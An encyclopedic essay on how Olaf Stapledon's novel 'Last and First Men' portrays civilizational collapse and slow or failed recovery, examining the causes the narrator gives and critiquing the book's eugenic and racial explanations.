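# Civilizational collapse and recovery in Olaf Stapledon's "Last and First Men"

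## The book and the fall of its first world state

*Last and First Men* (1930), by Olaf Stapledon, is a novel written as a history. It follows humanity through eighteen successive species, starting with our own, the First Men, from the First World War to humanity's end some two billion years later. Civilizations rise and fall throughout, and after several collapses people survive for thousands or even millions of years without rebuilding. Philosophers who study the long-run future now ask how likely humanity would be to recover from a global collapse. Stapledon imagined, in unusual detail, several worlds where recovery is very slow or fails.

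According to the University of Liverpool, Stapledon (1886–1950) drove ambulances under fire in the First World War, earned a doctorate in philosophy in 1925 and then taught the subject to adult classes on Merseyside. In *Olaf Stapledon*, the librarian Andy Sawyer attributes his turn to fiction to anxiety about where humanity was going and whether it could stay human along the way.

The narrator belongs to the eighteenth human species, the Last Men, who live on Neptune. He claims to be dictating through the brain of a writer of Einstein's day, who believes he is inventing the story. Individuals hardly appear in a history told from so far in the future. De Abaitua, in *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away*, describes the plot as a causal chain of civilizations rising and falling, and Heller (2022), in *Last and First Men by Olaf Stapledon*, lists only two principal characters,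 the narrator and human nature. The narrator also warns that his quick pace makes the history look like one disaster after another, when most of it is stagnation, filled with "countless almost identical lives".

In his preface Stapledon calls the book "an essay in myth creation" and denies that it is a prophecy. He defines a true myth as a story that expresses, often tragically, the highest things a culture can admire, and he doesn't claim to have written one. He expected some readers to find him too pessimistic, so he explains that he made our species destroy itself "for aesthetic purposes" and that he hopes the League of Nations will succeed in the real world. He tried to stay within what the science of 1930 allowed, and he thanks three Liverpool professors for their help while absolving them of his "deliberate extravagances". He worked out the causes of the falls in the book with some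 care, but he chose them to make a tragedy. He says he lets the world unite only after "the mentality of the race has been undermined", a choice that matters a great deal for what follows.

### Collapse, recovery and extinction

A *collapse* is the worldwide loss of large-scale government, industry and learning while some people survive. The First World State, the global civilization of the First Men, ends this way, and within two generations the survivors know civilization only as a legend. *Recovery* is the return to a comparable level of technology and organization. After the First World State falls, this takes a hundred thousand years, until a people in Patagonia build a second world civilization. *Extinction* leaves no survivors. The Last Men face it when a disorder spreads from a nearby star to the sun, and they estimate that within thirty thousand years nothing will be able to live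 anywhere near the sun.

An *unrecovered collapse* is one after which civilization never returns, though people may live on. The fall of the World State would have been one if the savages of the long dark age that followed had gone on chipping pebbles into tools until the sun died. An observer fifty thousand years into that dark age could not have known whether civilization would return, because even a very long failure to recover doesn't establish that recovery will never come.

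Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make much the same distinctions in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They consider a collapse irreversible only when people have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization, and a recovery need not bring back the old institutions or technologies. This is a looser test of recovery than a return to a comparable level. A model in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) describes recovery by the share of knowledge, technology and resources that survives a collapse and the delay before rebuilding. After the First World State falls, almost none of these survive and the delay is enormous, which is odd given how rich and orderly the state had been.

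### A civilization that ran on coal

Fuel is a worry in the story well before the World State exists. A serious oil shortage frightens the nations into putting the world's oil and coal under international control, with strict rules on their use. About a century later, engineers find a way to work Antarctica's huge deposits, which lie outside the control board's jurisdiction. The quarrel over them helps start a war between America and China that lasts a quarter of a century. Business leaders on both sides end it by bringing down their own governments, and by about 380 years after the First World War, a Financial Directorate of a dozen millionaires is running the planet.

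Their state lasts about four thousand years. It makes material progress for the first thousand and changes very little after that. People work four to six hours a day, fly their own small aeroplanes and live in towers up to three miles high. Cancer and tuberculosis have disappeared, and an eighty-year-old can expect another century of active life.

Even with careful use, the new oil runs out in less than three centuries, and from then on aeroplanes run on electricity from coal. The shock does some good, and during what the narrator calls the sanest thousand years of the World State, people resolve not to waste power and be blamed for it by later generations. They put windmills on every building and mountain range and turbines in every considerable waterfall, and draw heat from volcanoes and deep borings. They hope to solve the power problem permanently, but nobody finds a really satisfactory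 method, and volcanic heat only supplements the Antarctic coal.

The tides were another possible source of power, but the Sacred Order of Scientists forbade their use because it held that tidal motion comes from the heavens and is therefore holy.

That ban makes sense only within the state's religion, which worships movement. Its god, Gordelpus, the Prime Mover, demands swift and intricate activity from everyone, and flying is the highest form of it. Young people risk their lives in sacred aerobatics. Thousands of planes at a time dance in patterns over every religious centre, and for eight hundred years fliers have periodically spelled out scripture in a formation six thousand miles long, so that observers on other planets can read it. By the end, ritual flying uses more of the community's resources than all productive industry.

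About two centuries after the state was founded, the World President merged science with religion and put a select body of scientists on the public payroll as priests. This body, the Sacred Order, became the dominant power in the world and discouraged new ideas. Specialists could reason and experiment only within their official work, and each piece of research needed an expensive licence. Applicants had to show that the work would increase the world's activity, so research into using less power would have been hard to license. Science had also split into departments so intricate that no one could follow, or cared to criticize, the work of neighbouring departments. By the fourth millennium, life was so routine that no major new situations arose, and people had no practice in dealing with them.

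The narrator also relies heavily on another explanation, that intelligence itself had declined because the faithful refused to allow sterilization or contraception. This is a eugenic argument of a kind common in Stapledon's day, and it deserves no credit. Much of the story does not depend on it, because even clever people would have been stuck under those licensing rules.

### How it fell

The older coal-fields had been empty for centuries, and Antarctica had supplied most of the world's coal for so long that people had come to believe it was inexhaustible. The authorities censored the news that even the deepest possible borings had found no more coal, and when it got out, hardly anyone believed it at first. The narrator calls the failure of supplies sudden, but coal seams normally run out gradually, so censorship must have caused much of the suddenness.

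The obvious step was to stop the ritual flights, but believers found this almost unthinkable, and it would have undermined the fliers, a powerful aristocracy. According to an old legend, the scientists were guarding a divine secret of unlimited power, and the fliers instead demanded that they release it.

The scientists had no secret to release, so they played for time. They announced that the failure of coal was a test of faith, that Gordelpus would let them save the world once he had seen enough devotion, and that sacred flying should therefore increase. The world obeyed by abolishing luxury trades, cutting vital services to a minimum and sending the unemployed to work the land by hand, which reduced the power used by farm machines. These changes took more organizing ability than anyone had left, and confusion spread. For a while the sacrifice gave bored people a sense of purpose. As people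 went hungry, they lost this and began to have doubts they were too frightened to mention.

The scientists were privately searching old papers for the lost secret and trying dangerous experiments. Several poisoned or electrocuted themselves, and one accident blew up a large college. The public took the explosion for a display of divine power, so the scientists began to stage miracles as acts of Gordelpus. When a deputation of hungry workers came to ask for more flour, the scientists blew up the ground under them. When farmers in China went on strike for electricity, the scientists gassed thousands of them. Faith revived, and the state carried on for a time much as before.

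Soon whole districts were starving while harvests elsewhere rotted because there was no power to reap them. The President of the Physical Society at last proposed cutting ritual flying by half, a modest suggestion that brought down the regime. A prominent man argued on the radio that the scientists would not need to bargain if they had the secret, and he called the whole legend a lie. People everywhere then rose against the scientists and the government they controlled.

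Massacres and reprisals turned into civil wars. China and India declared independence but could not hold together. The American government held power longer by increasingly brutal means, and eventually used disease microbes on its own people. Medicine had decayed so far that nobody could stop the infection, which attacked the lungs and nerves and drove its victims mad. It emptied the American continent, then spread to Asia and Africa. Meanwhile, mobs that hated anything connected with authority wrecked the great wind and water stations, which were the world's only remaining large power supply.

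### Was it the coal?

The narrator begins his account of the downfall by blaming the failure of the coal supply, but a few lines later he says that a sane policy was available. These statements are consistent if the coal shortage triggered the crisis and society's inability to change its habits made it fatal. He says that the same crisis, earlier in the history of the species, might have shocked people into acting sensibly.

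The numbers he gives support this up to a point. If flying used more than all productive industry did, ending it would have cut their combined demand by more than half. If those two uses made up most of the total and consumption was steady, giving up sacred flight a thousand years before the end would have made the coal last about another thousand years. But it would still have run out. To escape altogether, the World State had to get far more energy from underground heat or use the tides, and its own rules hindered both.

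The narrator enjoys the irony that the old international fuel controls, which he praises as unusually sane, contributed largely to the downfall of civilization. They delayed the end of coal until people could no longer cope with it. If coal had run out in the first thousand years, a more inventive world would have dealt with it. The fault was not in thrift itself, since the early World State looked for substitutes while it saved fuel, but its descendants inherited the coal and stopped looking.

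Habit doesn't explain everything, for two reasons. First, the shortage was real. The narrator says that by the time the physicists proposed their compromise, many people would starve even if all the wind and water power went to the primary industries, so good sense could by then have reduced the suffering but not prevented it. Second, flying had a use. Earlier the narrator remarks that the world would probably not have stayed peaceful and united for so long without the thrill of dangerous aerobatics, which gave people an outlet for the aggression they had once spent on war. He doesn't return to this when he recommends abolishing the expense, though grounding the fliers to save coal might have ended the peace.

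Still, scarcity alone would have left a poorer and hungrier world with its windmills turning. People completed the collapse by releasing microbes and smashing the turbines. Summaries can blur the order of events. Heller writes that the First Men deplete their resources and health through "religious warfare", but that doesn't fit the World State, which burned its coal on worship in peacetime and went to war only after the coal had gone.

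The World State never has subatomic energy, so the collapse is not caused by its use, but the legend of it does harm. Centuries before the fall, a young physicist discovers how to annihilate matter, then destroys his work and kills himself. Because of the legend, the fliers demand subatomic power instead of economizing, and the scientists shield themselves by promising it. The power returns only in the time of the Patagonians, whose civilization it destroys.

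## The first dark age, the Patagonian revival and the subatomic disaster

About a tenth of the World State's farmers lived through its fall, and nearly everyone born afterwards descended from them. At the start of the novel's fifth chapter, *The Fall of the First Men*, the narrator says one might have expected these people to recover within a few generations, since they had much the same inborn nature as those who had run a world civilization with ease. Instead it took a hundred thousand years. This is less surprising than he suggests, because running a system is easier than building one, and after thousands of years of routine nobody alive had ever built one.

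The narrator offers many causes for the fall, some passing and some lasting, and thinks none would have been enough alone. The plague, which dulled even more minds than it deranged, struck when the fall would have been easiest to stop. Once it had passed, a devoted effort might still have rebuilt civilization on a modest scale, but the survivors were exhausted and in despair. Their beliefs about the universe had failed along with their government. The narrator compares these creatures of routine to ants in a flooded nest, which nobody would expect to start living like water beetles.

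Causes like these might account for a lost century or two. Children born after the plague had never learned the old routines, but they inherited some of the despair. Their elders bored them with stories of past marvels and took some satisfaction that the young could not recreate them.

### Life on a used planet

The first lasting cause was poverty. Without machines or chemical fertilizer, people spent their days tilling the soil and fighting off marauders. The largest social unit was a group of related families, and no ruler had enough surplus to support a government or a trained army. Coal and oil were gone. The remaining metal ores, including iron, lay too deep to reach without mechanical mining, so people went back to stone tools, which were worse than those their Stone Age ancestors had made.

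Science disappeared except for a few scraps of practical knowledge. The rest survived as garbled folklore, in which life evolved from fire as far as the apes, and then gods came down and mated with the apes to produce humans. People also kept carving a cross or swastika on their tools. Rebels against the World State had used this mark to represent a crashing aeroplane, but their descendants thought it was the sign of a divine ancestor.

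The ruined towers helped sustain a story that men had once flown against the gods and been struck down for it. Fear of offending the gods again made people wary of any new method of farming, hunting or defence. This may be the most convincing of the lasting causes, because it explains how a society could stay poor even when somebody had a good idea.

The shortage of metal is harder to believe, because the metal that miners had extracted was still on Earth. With so few people left, the first generations should have had more scrap than they could use from grounded aeroplanes and the turbines that mobs had wrecked. Iron rusts, but rust is an iron oxide, like most iron ore, and a smith can smelt it with charcoal.

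Two details in the book suggest a partial answer. The World State built its towers from advanced artificial materials that may have been useless to a village smith, and people who feared the old fliers might have left their ruins alone. But the narrator makes neither point and never mentions scrap. The omission matters because the Patagonians later dig very deep mines for metal, and one of those mines destroys them.

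Missing fuel can't explain the whole delay either. The coal never comes back, and the Patagonians build a civilization anyway.

### Did the species grow old?

The narrator puts most weight on a physical change. People were ageing earlier, which he finds it "tempting to call" the senescence of the species, though he says it was avoidable. For thousands of years people had lived under too much pressure in unnatural surroundings, which made the chemical balance of their bodies less stable. They must have passed this weakness on to their children, since it persists for a hundred thousand years after the pressure has gone.

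Both parts of this idea were familiar in 1930. *Diversification or sensory unification?* (2024), a study of European culture around 1900, describes an older theory that art is born, matures and dies like an organism. Applied to whole civilizations, the theory made it easy to blame the supposed decadence of the 1890s on a degenerating race. *A biosocial return to race?* (2022) describes a "pessimistic Lamarckism" in the eugenics of several countries, including Britain. Its adherents believed that generations of bad surroundings had damaged heredity in ways that nobody could quickly repair, which is very close to the narrator's explanation. Such ideas persisted after 1930. *The telomeric sync model of speciation* (2014) recounts that Otto Schindewolf was still publishing a theory in 1950 in which evolutionary lineages end in a phase of decline and abnormal forms.

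The fossil record gives little reason to think that species become more likely to die out as they age. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* (2024) sets out the biologist Leigh Van Valen's law of constant extinction, which holds that, under the same ecological conditions, a group's chance of dying out in a given period does not depend on how long it has existed. However, older fossil genera survive extinction events more often than younger ones. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* that this can happen without any change in the genera themselves, because the fragile ones die out early and leave mostly robust ones.

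There are exceptions. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* (2022) reports that age made no difference to insect lineages in stable periods, but that older lineages were more likely to disappear in the mass extinction about 252 million years ago. Dinosaurs show a similar pattern. The suggested reason is that older lineages were adapted to conditions before the crisis, not that they had weakened with age.

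These studies count lineages over millions of years, so they can't rule out that people within one species could start to age sooner. Natural selection might even produce that result in a violent world, if those who matured early left more children, but that is not the mechanism in the book. The theory also fits the story badly, since the ageing is at its worst when the Dark Age ends.

### The talk of racial stocks

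The narrator also attributes the revival partly to race. Over many millennia the survivors split into separate peoples, and some of these interbred to produce a people with "the ancient dignity of humanity" partly restored. He adds that racial conditions were better in South America than elsewhere, because the "Indian" and Peruvian stock had come to dominate there and its spirit had lain dormant under Americanized civilization.

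Crossing small, inbred populations can improve their health, but it doesn't give them a talent for civilization. A way of life can also last in remote valleys because parents teach it to their children, and much of what the narrator attributes to ancestry could be culture passed on this way.

The racial thinking is uglier in the chapter on the World State. Some of it is satire, such as an annual festival called the Sacred Lynching, which mocks American racism and the guilt behind it. But the narrator also describes Black dancing in his own voice as "sexual and primitive", and finds "some excuse" for the universal hatred of Jews, whom he accuses of clinging to tribal loyalty. The passage on Jews is antisemitic, and the narrator's great distance from events makes it sound like a finding.

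The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Race in SF* notes that unthinking racism and antisemitism were endemic in popular fiction for many years, but the book's eugenics was more deliberate. *Physiology Is Destiny* (2018), an article on Stapledon and H. P. Lovecraft, calls Stapledon's interest in eugenics as a route to utopia well known. De Abaitua found a note in Stapledon's papers in which the eugenicist Julian Huxley praised the book's "scientific plausibility". Boyarkina's *Posthumanism and Transhumanism in Last and First Men by Olaf Stapledon* (2025) argues that Stapledon thought law, education and social reform could never remove our species' faults, so utopia would need new kinds of human being. If she is right, the rest of the book works only if the First Men are biologically limited, which is a good reason not to treat their limits as a forecast.

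The narrator blames religion, schooling and research licences as well as heredity, so one reviewer goes too far in *Last and First Men revisited* by complaining that Stapledon never considered that anything but heredity could drive human behaviour. But the narrator does turn to heredity when he needs a cause that lasts a hundred thousand years.

### A slow people in a new country

More ordinary changes could have ended the Dark Age. The climate of southern South America improved, and a huge movement of the earth's crust raised new land from the sea, joining the continent to Antarctica. The new land had no ruins. The narrator doesn't connect the absence of ruins with the old fear of innovation, but a reader easily can. The Patagonians gave up the religion of fear and the legend of a magnificent past, and came to think of themselves as pioneers.

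The Patagonians were odd pioneers because they aged early. At fifteen, a Patagonian had greying hair, a lined face and stiffening joints, and was already slow to learn, though in good times he might live to seventy or eighty. No one could contribute much to culture before middle age. But the Patagonians were sober, peaceable and good at organizing. They also kept a tradition of human unity that had survived the Dark Age as a myth, and colonies they founded by sailing ship in Africa and Australia stayed loyal to the mother country.

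Earlier peoples had risen from barbarism to civilization, and fallen again, within a thousand years. The Patagonians took ten times as long to get from tribes to an organized society, but with fewer setbacks. Even so, their rise took only a tenth as long as the Dark Age before it. Slow learning therefore can't explain why recovery took so long to begin.

The Patagonians' religion grew out of their early ageing. A shepherd's son from the southern Andes became famous as the leader of a youth movement, teaching that anyone who kept an open heart need not grow old. By a biological accident he stayed young, and he fathered many children. At forty he taught instead that people should stop worshipping youth and grow up, and that life was a game to play well whether one won or lost. He laughed at the image of the Creator in the main temple and smashed it with a candlestick, and the authorities soon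 killed him.

His followers remembered the smashing better than the message. They worshipped him as the Divine Boy and believed in a God that human effort would bring into being, not one who had created the world. For some centuries the new faith and his many vigorous descendants gave Patagonia a golden age. Then the effect faded, and middle-aged believers turned him into a docile child whom young people had to imitate. The Patagonians still craved their lost vitality, and this shaped what they did with science when they got it.

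### What the printing plates brought back

Patagonian science had barely reached the level of Europe before Newton when archaeologists opened the basement of a ruined tower in China. They found metal plates covered in raised writing, used to print books a hundred thousand years earlier. The plates were made of an extremely durable artificial element. Scholars found other stores, worked out the dead language and within three centuries knew the outline of the lost civilization.

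The knowledge survived because somebody had recorded it on a material that lasted, while a hundred thousand years of storytelling had preserved almost none of it.

The discovery crushed the people who made it. They learned that an earlier civilization had achieved everything they had and then lost it, and that the ancient world had been mad as well as brilliant. Their scientists tested the old claims and separated the good physics of Europe and America from the nonsense of the World State. But many people called all of this learning a satanic lie, and could not bear that an earlier race had already possessed and spent the vitality they longed for. The modernizers, strongest on the Antarctic coast, hoped that knowledge might make up for lost youth. The two sides fought several wars, and after a couple of centuries the modernizers won because physics and chemistry had given them better weapons.

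The Patagonians had the old books but lacked coal and oil, which hampered them at every step. They made electricity from wind and water, dug for metals and built electric aeroplanes that never worked well. The narrator says they still had enough power. With fewer than a hundred million people and the whole planet's wind and water, they could never have matched the World State's luxury, but they might have reached "something like Utopia". They blamed a shortage of power for quarrels that industry had caused, and the narrator traces this belief to their craving for vitality. They also knew from their histories that someone had once found unlimited power.

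### The secret from Hartland Point

That discovery dates from a war between Europe and America, well before the World State. On Hartland Point, a headland in Devon, a young Chinese physicist shows forty representatives of an international scientific society an instrument like a rifle. One trigger makes the positive and negative charges in a patch of matter annihilate each other, and the reaction then spreads from atom to atom. A second trigger stops the reaction, which he says might otherwise continue until the planet had disintegrated. He aims at Lundy, an uninhabited island eleven miles away, and pulls both triggers in quick succession. The island, three miles of granite, blows apart, and the wave engulfs a passing ship.

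He expects the society to use the weapon to end war and govern the world. An elderly Frenchman objects that scientists are only human, that the power would turn them into tyrants and feed national hatreds, and that one day, "through some little error", it would blow up the world. A German calls refusal cowardly, but the meeting votes unanimously to destroy the instrument and every account of it.

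Before anyone can do so, the American air fleet appears. The people who have just voted now beg the inventor to use his weapon, including the American delegate, who thinks his son may be in the fleet. Only the Frenchman protests. The inventor destroys the planes one by one, burns the instrument and his notes, says that a worthier race may one day rediscover the secret, and falls dead.

The fleet had orders only to make a show of force over England while the two sides negotiated. Its destruction, the weapon's only use in war, enraged the Americans, who gassed the whole of Europe, killing the people the weapon was supposed to save. The European government had meanwhile tortured the surviving scientists for the secret. One of them, an English physicist, pretended to cooperate but deliberately led the research to a dead end, a deception the narrator credits with saving the planet. More than four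 thousand years later, the scientists of the dying World State wasted their last experiments on the same dead end.

Giving up the technology worked for a very long time, but people still remembered that an island and an air fleet had vanished. Knowing that such power was possible was enough to persuade the Patagonian government to pay for laboratories devoted solely to rediscovering it. Some people argued for research into ageing instead, but the ancients had left little biology to build on, and the best minds went into physics. The ancients' warning had also survived. The Patagonians agreed that giving up such a dangerous power had been wise, but decided that they themselves were level-headed enough to use it.

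The Patagonians took some five hundred years of intermittent work to rediscover the secret of subatomic power. The original inventor had needed ten years and had no legend to guide him, so a civilization with good enough physics might find the secret even if its predecessors left no trace of it. If the secret had been completely forgotten, the Patagonians would have had more time, perhaps a great deal, but they would still not have been safe. The plates gave them the physics as well as the temptation, and it is hard to see how they could have had the benefits of the physics without the risk.

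### The revolt at the mine

By then a small class of governors ran the world. They took the World State's contempt for intelligence as a warning, and for a long time they tested all children, including their own, and trained the brightest to rule. They gave everyone else food, clothing, sport and music, but told them from childhood that they were less able and barred them from politics and theoretical science. The official ideal was a people "simple, gay, vigorous, and loyal", much like the tamed version of the Divine Boy.

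Over about four centuries the governors became a hereditary caste. The narrator says this happened because high intelligence grew rarer among the workers. It could have happened without any change in heredity, since children who are told they are slow and never study theory will do badly in tests for choosing future governors. The governors eventually treated adult workers like infants, and the workers, who had material comfort but no share in running anything, came to hate them.

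The new power made this worse. The people expected it to end work altogether, but the governors first used it for dangerous mining at unheard-of depths. When the miners rioted, the governors turned the power on them. Then the managers of one mine forbade miners to teach their trade to their own sons, because training was a job for professionals. The people had strong parental feelings and little else of their own, and the ban started a revolt. The rebels seized a power unit and tampered with it until it ran out of control.

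The Patagonian process worked on only one fairly uncommon kind of atom, but the mountains above the mine held large deposits of it. Rays from the first explosion set off these deposits, which set off others along the Andes and the Rockies and across the Bering Strait into Asia, Europe and Africa. In reality, reactors and bombs release as energy under one per cent of the mass of the nuclei they split or fuse, and an explosion cannot set off a chain of ore deposits around the world.

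The fatal error came from people whom the scientists in charge had never allowed to understand the machine, although the Frenchman at Hartland Point had feared a small error by the scientists themselves. The oceans boiled in places, and steam and dust filled the air. Within three months, all but thirty-five of the world's two hundred million people were dead.

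## Survival without recovery in the later falls

The First Men eventually rebuild civilization after the World State falls, but not after the Patagonian disaster. They live on for ten million years without building another city, and civilization returns only with the new human species that replaces them.

### Thirty-five people

The survivors were the crew of an Arctic exploration ship, twenty-eight men and seven women, with two pet monkeys. They had been at sea for six months and had food for four years. Heat and storms kept them near the Pole for about two years. They then reached Norway, where their base town was flattened and skeletons lay in the streets. France had become a mass of volcanoes, so they turned back and crept along the Siberian coast until they anchored at the mouth of a river. Six men and two women had died on the way, leaving twenty-seven people.

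Some of them wanted to commit suicide, but a pregnant woman begged them to go on for the sake of her child. She died giving birth, but the baby lived. Within three years the party had a routine of hunting, building and growing maize and rice. The sailors then grew restless and wanted to look for better land, but the scientists, who understood how much of the planet was ruined, refused to leave. The quarrel turned violent when the leader killed a scientist for sleeping with the woman the group regarded as his. The two groups agreed to separate. Five men and two women stayed in Siberia, and ten men and two women sailed.

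Storms drove the ship to Labrador and wrecked it. Only the carpenter's mate, two women and the monkeys got ashore. The climate was even hotter than Siberia's, and over the ages the people's descendants turned into stooped, long-snouted animals that spread through the Americas and into Africa. There a species of clever monkeys, presumably descended from the ship's pets, kept them as beasts of burden and ate them.

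The Siberian settlement, the branch that stayed human, once shrank to two men and one woman. It later grew to a few thousand, the most its strip of coast could feed. The other branch lost its humanity and filled two continents.

The Siberians also declined, but more slowly. The narrator blames the tropical heat and perhaps inbreeding. When ice later covered the hills where they quarried stone, they began making tools from bone because it didn't occur to them to use stone from the valleys. Their language shrank to a few grunts and some expressions of feeling, though they remained sociable and devoted to their children. Near the end of the ten million years, a group of them drifted to the Asian mainland on an iceberg, and those left behind eventually died out.

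Their descendants multiplied in Asia and evolved into the Second Men, who were larger, cleverer and more generous, and lived for about 190 years. The two species could not normally interbreed, and the last tribes of the First Men died out, never having recovered from their collapse. Stapledon's narrator can treat this collapse as an interruption only because he counts all eighteen species, including one of giant brains in concrete towers, as "man".

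### The stone library

The leader of the Siberian party, a young biologist, never expected to rebuild anything himself. The scientists had calculated that most of the planet would be uninhabitable for millions of years. He planned to keep a remnant of people alive and to leave them a record of what the Patagonians had known.

Each adult took a field of knowledge, drafted a section on slate and gave it to the others to criticize. They then cut the final text into tablets of hard stone. Over the years they made many thousands, covering history, physics, chemistry, biology, psychology and geometry, and stored them in a prepared cave. They also made a huge pictorial dictionary and grammar so that strangers could learn the language.

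Their children hated the carving. They had never seen the civilization they were supposed to preserve, and they preferred hunting, dancing and telling stories to chipping at granite. They broke with their elders when the leader ordered the eldest girl, who had helped at the birth that killed her mother, to have a child with her half-brother. She refused, and when he insisted, she dropped her engraving tool and ran. Within a few years the young had taken over, and only the old went on carving.

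One boy did change his mind after the hind limbs of a seal made him curious about biology, but the plan could not depend on such luck. Later generations held the library sacred even as they lost the ability to read it, and they stayed loyal to the future after forgetting what they were supposed to do for it.

The Second Men found the cave by chance as they prepared to sink a shaft for underground heat. The tablets were broken, weathered and out of order, but scholars used the dictionary to piece the texts together. By then the Second Men's science and philosophy had passed the best work of the First Men, so the library taught them almost nothing about nature, though a great deal about how an earlier species had thought. Only a biography of the Divine Boy gave them more than this, because his last words helped them express a religious feeling they had been ashamed of.

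The Patagonians' printing plates had reached readers who still had much to learn from them. The Siberian record was better designed, since it came with its own dictionary, but its readers found it too late to need it. A library can speed up recovery only if it survives and people find it while they still have something to learn from it. The Siberians could do very little about when theirs was found. A cave on a remote northern coast may even have been a poor choice, because nobody was likely to dig there without advanced engineering.

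### World societies without coal

The Second Men built three world societies despite having no coal or oil. During their rise, the African monkeys sent them nuts infected with a disease that killed most of the species and destroyed its civilization. An ice age also pushed them into southern India. Their brains began to outgrow their skulls, and they might have died out if a healthier variety had not appeared in North America.

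The first world society relied on muscle and wind for power. Sailing ships, coaches and caravans linked five continental communities, and farmers irrigated deserts and terraced mountains. Everyone did a share of the drudgery, practised a craft and still had time for leisure. The society lasted many thousands of years, until a virus that disturbed the glands made people everywhere tired. They abandoned the hills and deserts, and their crafts decayed. The nations lost touch and eventually forgot that the others existed.

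Many thousands of years later, several peoples who had developed separately formed a second world society. The narrator first says that both world societies lasted many thousands of years, but later gives the second only a few centuries. A nation of monotheists tried to convert everyone else, and both sides fought until they had burned the cities and poisoned the rivers and the air. Rebuilding took thousands of years.

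The third society began much as the first had and then developed science. Its people made chemical fertilizer and generated electricity from wind and water. After many failures they learned to drive dynamos with volcanic and underground heat, which the First World State had never managed, and this transformed their economy within a few years.

One of the first two societies fell to a disease that nobody understood and the other to a religious war. The narrator calls their collapse "not altogether surprising" because they had no coal or oil, but his own account doesn't support this explanation. Machines would have made the war worse and would not have cured the virus, though a richer society might have developed the medicine to detect it. At most, the lack of fuel kept these societies simple. The Second Men are also an unusually favourable case, because Stapledon made them far less selfish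 than we are and quicker to drop bad habits.

### Thirty million years of nothing

The third society was planning to improve human nature when the Martians arrived. The Martians were clouds of microscopic units that communicated by radiation and could act as a single mind. They came for water and vegetation, and to rescue diamonds, which they worshipped, from human owners. They could not recognize people as intelligent, so nobody could negotiate with them.

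Humans learned to destroy the Martian clouds with artificial lightning, but the remains broke up into a dust that infected the lungs. After the first major war, the survivors cleared the air, and most of the permanently ill chose to kill themselves when they could no longer work, so that a small healthy generation could rebuild. The Martians returned at irregular intervals for fifty thousand years, and each recovery was slower and less complete.

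The Martians then settled on Earth. The Second Men rebuilt a modest and mostly peaceful civilization behind electric barriers, but no longer had the confidence to attempt anything new. They had tried to see their suffering as part of a larger beauty, and over many generations they came to believe they had failed. Their society eventually became violent and divided. During the last war, a scientist announced a microbe that would kill both the Martians and the whole human race. People applauded and released it at once, without debate.

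The microbe exterminated the Martians on both planets. A few people with some natural resistance, living in tropical forests where the microbe was weaker, recovered from the infection. They had "a world rich and unpossessed" and the abilities of the most gifted species so far. The narrator says they should have made up the lost ground in a few thousand years at most, but they made no progress for thirty million years.

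He insists that they had not become stupid. They quickly invented ways to make by hand what factories had made, and they coped easily with floods and epidemics. But they did no more work than they had to, and they thought the best life was to lie in the shade for as many days as possible. In time they gave up farming because wild food was plentiful, and they almost stopped speaking because nothing new ever happened. In middle age they became so absent-minded that they starved.

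People here kept their intelligence but lost the will to use it, unlike those in Siberia, whose intelligence had failed while they still wanted to understand.

The narrator gives two reasons why the Second Men did not recover. The first is that the old taught the young almost nothing except that humanity had failed. This is believable and could have done lasting damage, but he admits that healthy children would have reacted with optimism. So he adds that centuries of despair had altered the "germ-plasm", the material of heredity, and that children were now born listless. He thinks a coarser species would have escaped this, but the Second Men were so well integrated that a religious defeat could spoil their enjoyment of food and love affairs, and eventually harm their children.

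Biologists know of no way for a people's despair to become a hereditary trait that lasts for millions of years. Natural selection should also have worked against such a trait. Some children would have been born slightly more alert than their parents, and adults who remembered to eat would have lived longer and looked after more of their children. Over thirty million years, even a small advantage should have spread. The best defence of the narrator is that the forest provided so much that alertness hardly mattered. This would also fit the end of the period, when the sea cuts off a group on an island, the climate there turns cold and a new species evolves.

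Much of the stagnation can be explained without heredity. These people were few, well fed, scattered and without books, and such conditions could plausibly hold back civilization for a very long time. Our own species has existed for roughly 300,000 years but took up farming only in the last twelve thousand or so, and nobody attributes that delay to a spiritual illness. But thirty million years is about a hundred times as long as our species has existed, and only Stapledon's hereditary despair is meant to last that long.

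The narrator calls the people of this age innocents, perfectly adapted to a simple life that was in many ways enviable. But he regrets that they were too drowsy to notice even the good things they had.

### The later falls

The Third Men, the species that evolved on the island, were small, musical and fascinated by breeding animals. They eventually bred the Fourth Men, or Great Brains, enormous human brains kept alive by pumps in towers forty feet across. The Great Brains designed the Fifth Men, who built the greatest civilization on Earth. The Fifth Men later fled to Venus, and the story ends on Neptune.

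| Fall | Cause | Who survives | Time until civilization returns | What returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Men's many cultures | Disease, industrial wars, misguided breeding schemes | Third Men | Often thousands of years, sometimes far longer | New cultures, mostly devoted to breeding living things |
| Great Brains destroy their makers | Third Men revolt; the Brains send an army of human slaves | The Brains, the slaves and a few caged captives | No gap | The Brains stay in power and later design the Fifth Men |
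| Fifth Men's war with the Great Brains | The Brains try to rule the species they made | A reduced population of Fifth Men | Not stated | A civilization that lasts many millions of years |
| Flight to Venus | The moon nears Earth; disease and heat then ruin the colony | Scattered island tribes | Millions of years | Farming and crafts, then many civilizations |
| Repeated falls on Venus | Epidemics, meteorites, social breakdown | Sixth Men | Varies | Similar empires and faiths, over 200 million years |
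| End of the Flying Men, the seventh species | Their flightless offspring enslave them | The flightless | No gap | An industrial society |
| Flight to Neptune | A gas cloud hits the sun; Neptune then overwhelms the colony | Animals descended from humans | Over 300 million years | Villages first, world states much later |
| Repeated falls on Neptune | Mainly the limits of the Fourteenth Men's own nature | Fourteenth Men | Not stated | World civilizations, again and again |
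| End of the Last Men | A nearby star's disorder spreads to the sun | Nobody | Never | Nothing, unless their seeds take root elsewhere |

Energy causes few of these falls. The Third Men built three industrial world civilizations. One ran on wind and falling water and lasted about 100,000 years, one ran on the tides for about 50,000, and one ran on underground heat for about 250,000. All three lasted far longer than the coal-burning World State. The tidal civilization wasted so much power that it measurably disturbed the moon's orbit.

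The Fifth Men came closest to surviving a planetary disaster by good planning. They had millions of years of warning that the moon would break up and fall on the Earth. They built spaceships, gave Venus breathable air, and reduced their population from ten billion to the roughly hundred million that Venus could support. They also exterminated the planet's intelligent native sea creatures. Then they moved everyone to Venus, along with their most precious cultural treasures.

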